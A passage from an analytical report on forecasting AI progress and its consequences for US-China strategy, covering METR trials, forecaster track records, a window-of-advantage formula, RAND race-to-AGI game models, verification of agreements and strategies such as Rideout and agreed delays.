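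Controlled trials have found smaller effects. In early 2025 METR let experienced programmers use AI on some tasks and not on others, and the AI made them 19 per cent slower. METR (2026) repeated the trial with later tools and estimated that AI made the same programmers 18 per cent faster and new recruits 4 per cent faster, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. The 2026 estimates may be too low, because some of the programmers and tasks that gained most from AI had dropped out of the experiment.

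Other tests check whether AI can come up with research ideas as well as write code. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both sets of results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result from METR's November update. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful.

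Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a program can check the answer and hard when only an expert can judge it, perhaps months later. So AI is improving quickly at writing and testing code, and more slowly at choosing what to investigate. A company can still speed up its research a great deal if people choose the questions and AI agents do the rest, but its progress is then limited by how many good questions those people can ask. Progress would accelerate much more if models also learned to choose good questions. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role at Anthropic.

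A new method can also speed up AI progress for a few years without starting a self-reinforcing cycle. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### How well forecasters have done

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. When respondents were asked instead when machines could do every occupation, their combined answer was 2116, although a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. The survey predates AI agents that could do much programming. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the respondents also thought that once AI outperformed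 people at most tasks, technological progress would have at least an even chance of becoming more than ten times faster within five years.

Forecasters with a record of accuracy also expected slower progress than occurred. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

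People who study AI trends full time have also overestimated the pace of progress. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. According to Naam, its chart for rapid progress had AI completing software tasks that take people several months by late 2026. A month's work is about 170 hours, so the 27 hours that METR measured falls far short, even allowing for METR's harder tasks.

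Cotra's forecast is more instructive because she gave a range. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 per cent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 appeared, she decided she had been much too cautious and raised her estimate to over 100 hours. The 27 hours reported in November is close to her first estimate, but it does not quite refute the second, because she had METR's older kind of task in mind and had warned that METR might be unable to measure horizons that long.

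The METR report on Anthropic led forecasters to revise their predictions again. Kokotajlo wrote that the "intelligence explosion" would apparently happen in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, and said that anyone who had followed the companies' statements should have changed their mind months earlier.

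These forecasts are not independent, because the forecasters belong to a small community, read each other's work and were reacting to the same report, whose key evidence few of them had seen. Their estimates have also moved back and forth within months, so a government that adopted the latest one would have to expect it to change again. But people who expected slow progress have been less accurate about how AI performs on tests than those who expected fast progress, and the alarmed forecasts will soon be easy to check because 2027 is close.

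### How forecasts about armed forces turned out

Few predictions about military AI were precise enough to score. Several predictions from 2017 to 2021 that gave dates were about China. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chair of a Pentagon advisory board, said that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. Robert Work thought in 2018 that China had already caught up in several fields.

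Schmidt's first two dates have passed. The leading language model of 2020, GPT-3, was American and had no Chinese equal, and China's best models are still some months behind America's. Schmidt was right that Chinese AI would improve enormously, but American AI improved as well, so the two countries' ranking changed much less than the technology did. Both men also wanted the United States to spend more on AI, which gave them a reason to emphasise the danger.

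In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired and Work helped to lead, told Congress that the US armed forces should be "AI-ready" by 2025. This was a target rather than a prediction, and the commission warned that the country was far from meeting it. The forces missed it by the commission's own broad definition, which included ordinary soldiers having basic digital skills and access to AI tools. In April 2025 the Pentagon still had no framework for linking the services' sensors and weapons, and it did not open a language-model service to all its staff until December. The Replicator programme also missed its target, delivering hundreds of autonomous systems instead of thousands.

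In air combat, AI has advanced faster in demonstrations than in deployment. In August 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in a simulator. Defense Secretary Mark Esper then said that a contest between real aircraft would follow in 2024. It took place early, in September 2023, when software flew a modified F-16 against a crewed one. Yet the US Air Force did not begin flying prototypes of the uncrewed fighters it means to buy until August 2025, and planned to have them in service only towards the end of the decade.

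An aircraft that can win a test fight still needs a budget, a contract, a factory, maintenance crews, tactics and commanders who will risk a mission on it. Better software speeds up few of these. Researchers can also learn overnight whether a model has passed a test, while an air force may need years to learn whether a new unit works. This helps explain why forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress in the laboratory and overestimate how quickly armed forces adopt it in peacetime.

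Forecasts can underestimate how quickly armies adopt technology in wartime. In 2021 hardly anyone predicted how many drones Ukraine would soon be making, or how many casualties they would cause. The Ukrainian and Russian armies adopted existing technology quickly because units that did not adapt lost soldiers within days.

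## What the uncertain pace does to strategic forecasts and plans

Even if a government knew exactly when an AI capability would appear, it could not tell whose armed forces would use it first, because that also depends on how quickly rivals copy it and how quickly each military adopts it. Forecasters tend to underestimate how fast laboratories advance and overestimate how fast peacetime armed forces change. These errors may offset each other in a forecast of when a weapon will enter service, but that does not help predict which country will have it first.

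### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a US company develops software that can steer a large swarm of drones through heavy jamming. US forces need time to adopt it. Chinese developers need time to copy it, and then the PLA needs time to adopt the copy. The period in which US forces have the swarm and Chinese forces do not is the leader's window of advantage:

window = copying lag + rival's adoption time − leader's adoption time

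Three invented cases, in months, show how much the answer can vary:

| Situation | Copying lag | Rival's adoption time | Leader's adoption time | Leader's window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick copying, slow adoption by both | 6 | 18 | 24 | 0 |
| Slow rival, quick leader | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| Quick rival, slow leader | 3 | 12 | 30 | −15 |

A window of zero means both forces get the swarm in the same month. A negative window means the country that invented the software fields it after the other country, in this case 15 months later.

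These copying lags are realistic. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, puts the US lead in the most advanced models at two to three months, down from an assumed year or more. The Institute for Progress puts it at 6.5 months. Adoption times are harder to estimate because they vary so much between projects. For example, the Pentagon succeeded with armoured vehicles but failed with Replicator drones.

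Suppose a forecaster estimates 6, 18 and 24 months for the three inputs, and each estimate could be wrong by up to six months either way. The window could then be anywhere from 18 months in the leader's favour to 18 months in the rival's. Even a forecaster who is fairly accurate about every input may therefore be unable to say who will be ahead.

The date of the breakthrough does not appear in the formula, because a delay would push back both countries' schedules equally. The date still matters, because the danger of a window depends partly on when it opens. A Chinese advantage in 2028, when the United States may still be rebuilding its missile stocks, would be more dangerous than one of the same length in 2032.

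The formula also suggests that a government could gain the most by speeding up adoption. If US forces adopted new software a year sooner, the window would grow by as much as if China took a year longer to copy it. But delaying the copying by a year would mean nearly tripling the lead that the Institute for Progress estimated. The Cipher Brief makes a similar argument about the economy, that the advantage goes to the country that spreads AI through its industries first, and that this is probably China. Its evidence includes China's 54 per cent share of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, which is relevant to drone production but tells us little about how quickly the PLA can retrain its officers.

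The formula's main weakness is that it treats each capability separately. If AI helps design its own successor, the leader may have a third generation of software by the time its rival has copied the first, and the copying lag may grow. A six-month lag that doubled with each yearly generation would reach four years after three generations. *Nuclear fallacy*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and treats the winner's monopoly as nearly infinite in length. Delaney thinks progress from advanced AI to superintelligence would probably take months to years, which would give China time to notice and respond. He concedes that an unexpected jump could surprise China, but thinks one is unlikely because progress so far has been fairly steady.

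### Weapons that must last until late in the century

Most major weapons stay in service for far longer than any AI forecast covers. In 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, US shipbuilders formally began work on the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles. They are due to finish it in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, use this example to argue that US defence plans rest on outdated assumptions. Writing from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, they add that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

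In their account, defence planning depends on how long a country takes to develop its weapons and how fast science gives opponents new ways to defeat them. The two used to move at compatible speeds, but AI is accelerating the science unevenly. An analyst in 2016 who extrapolated from past progress in predicting the shapes of complex proteins would not have expected today's accuracy until the 2070s. One AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045.

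These examples show that extrapolation can fail badly, but they come from problems unusually well suited to AI, with plenty of training data and answers that researchers could check. In November 2025, the three researchers also knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority.

The argument that such a breakthrough would be hard to predict is more persuasive. In the example given, half a dozen experts, each paid $20,000 a month, produce one promising idea for breaking a code each year, at a cost of roughly a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, so they would be better value even if each idea were a million times less likely to work. This applies only where a correct answer is easy to recognise, as in code-breaking. In such fields, a rival with enough computing power could find a weakness at any time, and would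 have good reason to keep it secret.

A long service life is less of a handicap if a weapon can take new equipment. The B-52 bomber first flew in 1952, and the US Air Force still uses it because engineers have kept replacing its electronics and missiles. If the navy could add a new capability only by building a new class of submarine, its adoption time would be at least 132 months. A rival that copied the capability in six months and fitted it to existing ships in another 36 would then be at least seven and a half years ahead. Navies avoid this by updating software and sensors during a ship's life. They can do little to change a hull's size or basic quietness, so building the Columbia class is a bet that submarines will still be hard to find in the second half of the century.

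Generous and colleagues would hedge that bet by preparing many ways to retaliate, including weapons the United States has developed but never deployed. They acknowledge that this could set off a destabilising arms race.

### A model of the race to AGI

Forecasts of AI also affect how fast governments try to develop it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a simple model of that choice for RAND. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The rules of their game are as follows:

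1. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. Accelerating means putting less effort into reducing risks.
2. One country builds AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, the benefit of using AGI that somebody else has developed.
3. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than 0.5.
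4. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse, loss of control over the AI, or conflict between great powers.

If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x but brings the cost c. The net gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. If the rival accelerates, the country pays c whatever it does, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating too. Accelerating is therefore the better choice in every case if:

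(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 0.2. The left-hand side is then 0.3 × 60, or 18, and the outcome depends on whether the shared cost is above or below that:

| Shared cost c | Both at normal pace | Only one accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 each | 78 for the accelerating country, 42 for the other | 60 each |
| 25 | 70 each | 63 for the accelerating country, 27 for the other | 45 each |

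With a cost of 10, each country is tempted to accelerate, and both end up with 60 instead of 70. With a cost of 25, a country that accelerates alone ends up worse off, so both can stay at the normal pace. But each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, because it would get 45 instead of 27. At that cost, a government should accelerate if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 28 per cent. Moderate distrust is therefore enough to start a race that both governments consider harmful.

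The difference between A and B is closely related to the window of advantage. If rivals can copy AGI in a few months and adopt it quickly, being first is worth little. If A − B fell from 60 to 20, the left-hand side would be 6, and a shared cost of 10 would be enough to make restraint possible. A government's decision to race therefore depends on estimates of how quickly rivals could copy and adopt AGI, which nobody can make with much confidence.

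A race can begin even if the countries disagree about A − B. Suppose Washington thinks it is 60 and Beijing thinks it is 20, and both put the shared cost at 10. Washington accelerates. Beijing would have preferred that neither did, but once it expects Washington to accelerate, it gains 6 by doing the same. This result depends on the basic model leaving out the cost of the extra chips, electricity and staff, which makes racing look too attractive. If Beijing had to spend 10 on these, it would let the United States race alone.

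Abraham and colleagues list other limits of their model. It covers two countries with identical payoffs and beliefs, and assumes that governments direct their companies. Because it also assumes that AGI will arrive and will be a sharp break from earlier AI, it cannot be used to judge whether gradual or sudden AI progress is more likely. The shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Accelerating might even lower a country's chance of being first, if small accidents caused a public backlash that stalled its programme.

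### How nearness changes the bargain

In a longer version of the game, the two countries choose their pace each round until AGI arrives, and earn some return from ordinary AI in the meantime. They can agree to keep to the normal pace, and that if either breaks the deal, both will accelerate from then on.

Suppose each round is a year and the shared cost is 10. Ordinary AI earns each country 5 a year if both keep to the normal pace, 4 if both accelerate, and 9 for a country that accelerates alone. If AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in any year, keeping a deal to stay at the normal pace is worth 90 to each country and breaking it about 84. If the chance is 60 per cent, keeping the deal is worth about 73 and breaking it about 75. Cheating becomes more attractive when AGI seems near because the country expects fewer years of lower returns afterwards, and one year's head start may settle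 who gets AGI.

A changed forecast could therefore end a deal even if neither country had done anything new, and several forecasts changed in 2026. But distant AGI helps cooperation only if the two countries earn less from racing in the meantime than from restraint. If racing gave them better commercial products and higher returns, a longer wait would make the deal harder to keep.

The punishment also works only if somebody notices the cheating. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* examines this with a model in which each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry, then repeatedly chooses to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. As the rivals come to believe that AGI is near, verification deters cheating less because less time remains to punish it. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of detecting a secret project each month, they have a 98 per cent chance of finding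 it within three years but only 47 per cent within six months. The paper therefore recommends agreeing in advance on consequences that would still apply after AGI arrived. It also argues that a state cannot prove its compliance to a rival unless it can see what its own companies are doing, which would require measures such as registers of computing capacity and audits of data centres.

### Sabotage and human players

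The model by Abraham and colleagues lets countries race, but not attack each other's projects. Root starts from a version that allows such attacks. Cooperation still brings the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that each country sabotages the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play can support cooperation in one model and undermine it in the other, depending on the options and payoffs the researcher chooses, so the general claim that rivals learn to cooperate over time is not enough to predict whether they will.

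People may not behave as either model predicts, and RAND has also begun to study the race with human players. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game about when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI programme. The designers want to learn how players' beliefs about the speed and direction of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. They present their findings from early plays as observations and hypotheses. Researchers cannot estimate from a few plays how often real governments would attack, but they can find motives and misunderstandings that a table of payoffs leaves out.

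An earlier set of RAND exercises did find a link between beliefs and behaviour. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants recommended US government responses to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures, as the race model predicts when A − B rises. However, the participants were not risking a real war, and people who already favoured aggressive policies may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage.

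### Plans that depend on one pace

Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a reposted essay, shows how much US strategy depends on guesses about AI. It describes eight possible worlds, based on three questions: whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced models. If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is racing for it, the United States might need a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. If China is not racing, the United States could slow down for safety. If copying is easy, a single national project would add little security, because rivals would soon have whatever it built. The essay usefully exposes hidden assumptions, but its three questions do not cover how long US forces take to adopt AI, which can affect how long a US advantage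 lasts as much as copying can.

Some people would plan for the most extreme of these scenarios. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that democracies had to get it first. He also wanted them to have a comfortable lead for safety, since two countries in a close race would feel forced to abandon caution. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, a country that waited might never catch up.

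The essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races* argues that a country that reached AGI a year or two before China would have to either stop China from catching up, which could mean war, or lose its advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the United States needs to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models becomes military domination. The window calculation supports these doubts, since a year's lead in models gives no advantage in the field if the leader takes a year longer than its rival to adopt them. Aschenbrenner's argument about safety has another problem, because a government that gained its lead by neglecting safety would have to stop and repair the damage just when it most feared losing that lead.

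In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president and former Pentagon official, warns against designing a strategy around only one danger. For example, he objects to a crash programme because it could provoke China into racing. He also objects to halting AI development until researchers are sure they can control it, because China or another country might use the pause to get ahead.

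The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now recommends an agreed delay. In its *AI 2040*, the world postpones superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and allows dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders. Countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a deliberate version of the deterrence by sabotage that others have proposed. In terms of the race model, publishing all research would make being first much less valuable, which would weaken the motives both to race and to cheat.

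An agreed delay works only if there is enough time to build trust and develop methods of inspection. If AGI is only a year or two away, the inspectors may not be ready. If nobody could have built superintelligence before 2040 anyway, governments would have accepted years of intrusive inspection for nothing. Publishing all research would help criminals and terrorists as well as law-abiding companies. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* proposes less open verification, in which each side could confirm what the other's weapons can and cannot do without learning how they work. Governments would find this easier to accept, but only if they thought the other side could not cheat on the tests.

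### Plans meant to work at any pace

Some strategists would rather prepare for an unknown pace than try to control it. In their AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals acquire them, so that a rival would have less to gain from an attack.

RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026) takes its name from Cold War nuclear planning. In the 1950s each superpower feared a surprise attack that would destroy its weapons. By the late 1960s both had second-strike forces that could "ride out" such an attack. In the podcast, Frelinger and Mueller compare the path to AGI to taking a boat through unmapped rapids. The government has limited control over the speed of the water and cannot see far ahead, so its main task is to stay upright. Frelinger thinks this stage could last much longer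 than many people expect, because AI will advance unevenly across fields.

A simple calculation shows when resilience is a better plan than racing. Suppose a crash programme is worth 10 if AGI arrives soon, brings a lasting advantage and comes to the United States first, but loses 2 otherwise. Resilience is worth 3 whatever happens. The crash programme is better only if the chance of all three conditions holding is above about 42 per cent. If each has an independent 70 per cent chance, all three hold only 34 per cent of the time, and resilience is better. At 80 per cent each, the combined chance is 51 per cent, and the crash programme is better. Two people who disagree only slightly about each forecast can therefore recommend opposite strategies.

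Rideout also has weaknesses. It is meant to work at any pace of AI development, but it takes time to carry out. The superpowers needed more than a decade to build nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, and the United States may not have that long to protect its data centres, power supplies and networks. If one country's lead grew very quickly, the other might be left with well-protected data centres and no answer to its rival's new weapons. Kreps would add that a long, uncertain approach to AGI is itself dangerous, so a government should do more than endure it. Rideout also does little about the danger of losing control of AI, because it does not limit the pace of development. Mueller says in the podcast that the strategy focuses on geopolitics and that AI raises other concerns.

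RAND published a broader proposal by Matt Chessen in September 2026. In a RAND video about it, *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Chessen argues that seven common strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, all depend on assumptions that nobody can yet confirm. He wants the United States to keep its ability to choose among them, because committing too early or too late would rule some of them out. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the plan calls for investment in AI safety, better information about AI systems at home and abroad, tools for checking future agreements, reform of the security agencies, and emergency plans.

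Keeping several options open costs money every year, and some expire if nobody acts. An agreed halt requires inspection methods that take years to develop, and a crash programme requires power stations and factories that take at least as long to build. Officials would also have to recognise when to commit, although AI progress has no obvious thresholds. Segal points out that the leading companies hold most of the knowledge about new models' strengths and weaknesses. Governments would therefore have to rely partly on firms whose income and regulation depend on what they report.

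A less demanding approach is to begin with measures that would be worth having at any pace. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* selects policies that have small downsides or clear benefits even if AI never automates its own research, such as giving the government more information about that research and developing technology to verify agreements between rivals. It also excludes policies that would put more cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. These measures would help with both Rideout and an agreed delay. But keeping the downsides small limits what they can achieve, and a government that took only these steps would be badly prepared for very fast progress.

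RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that the United States should plan now for the most difficult futures, because its policymakers often saw earlier upheavals coming but did not plan for their most challenging forms and had to improvise. Such planning is safest for dangers that the United States can prepare for without alarming anyone, such as cyberattacks on its own power grid. Preparations for a rival's superintelligence could look to Beijing like preparations to use an American one, and China might accelerate in response.
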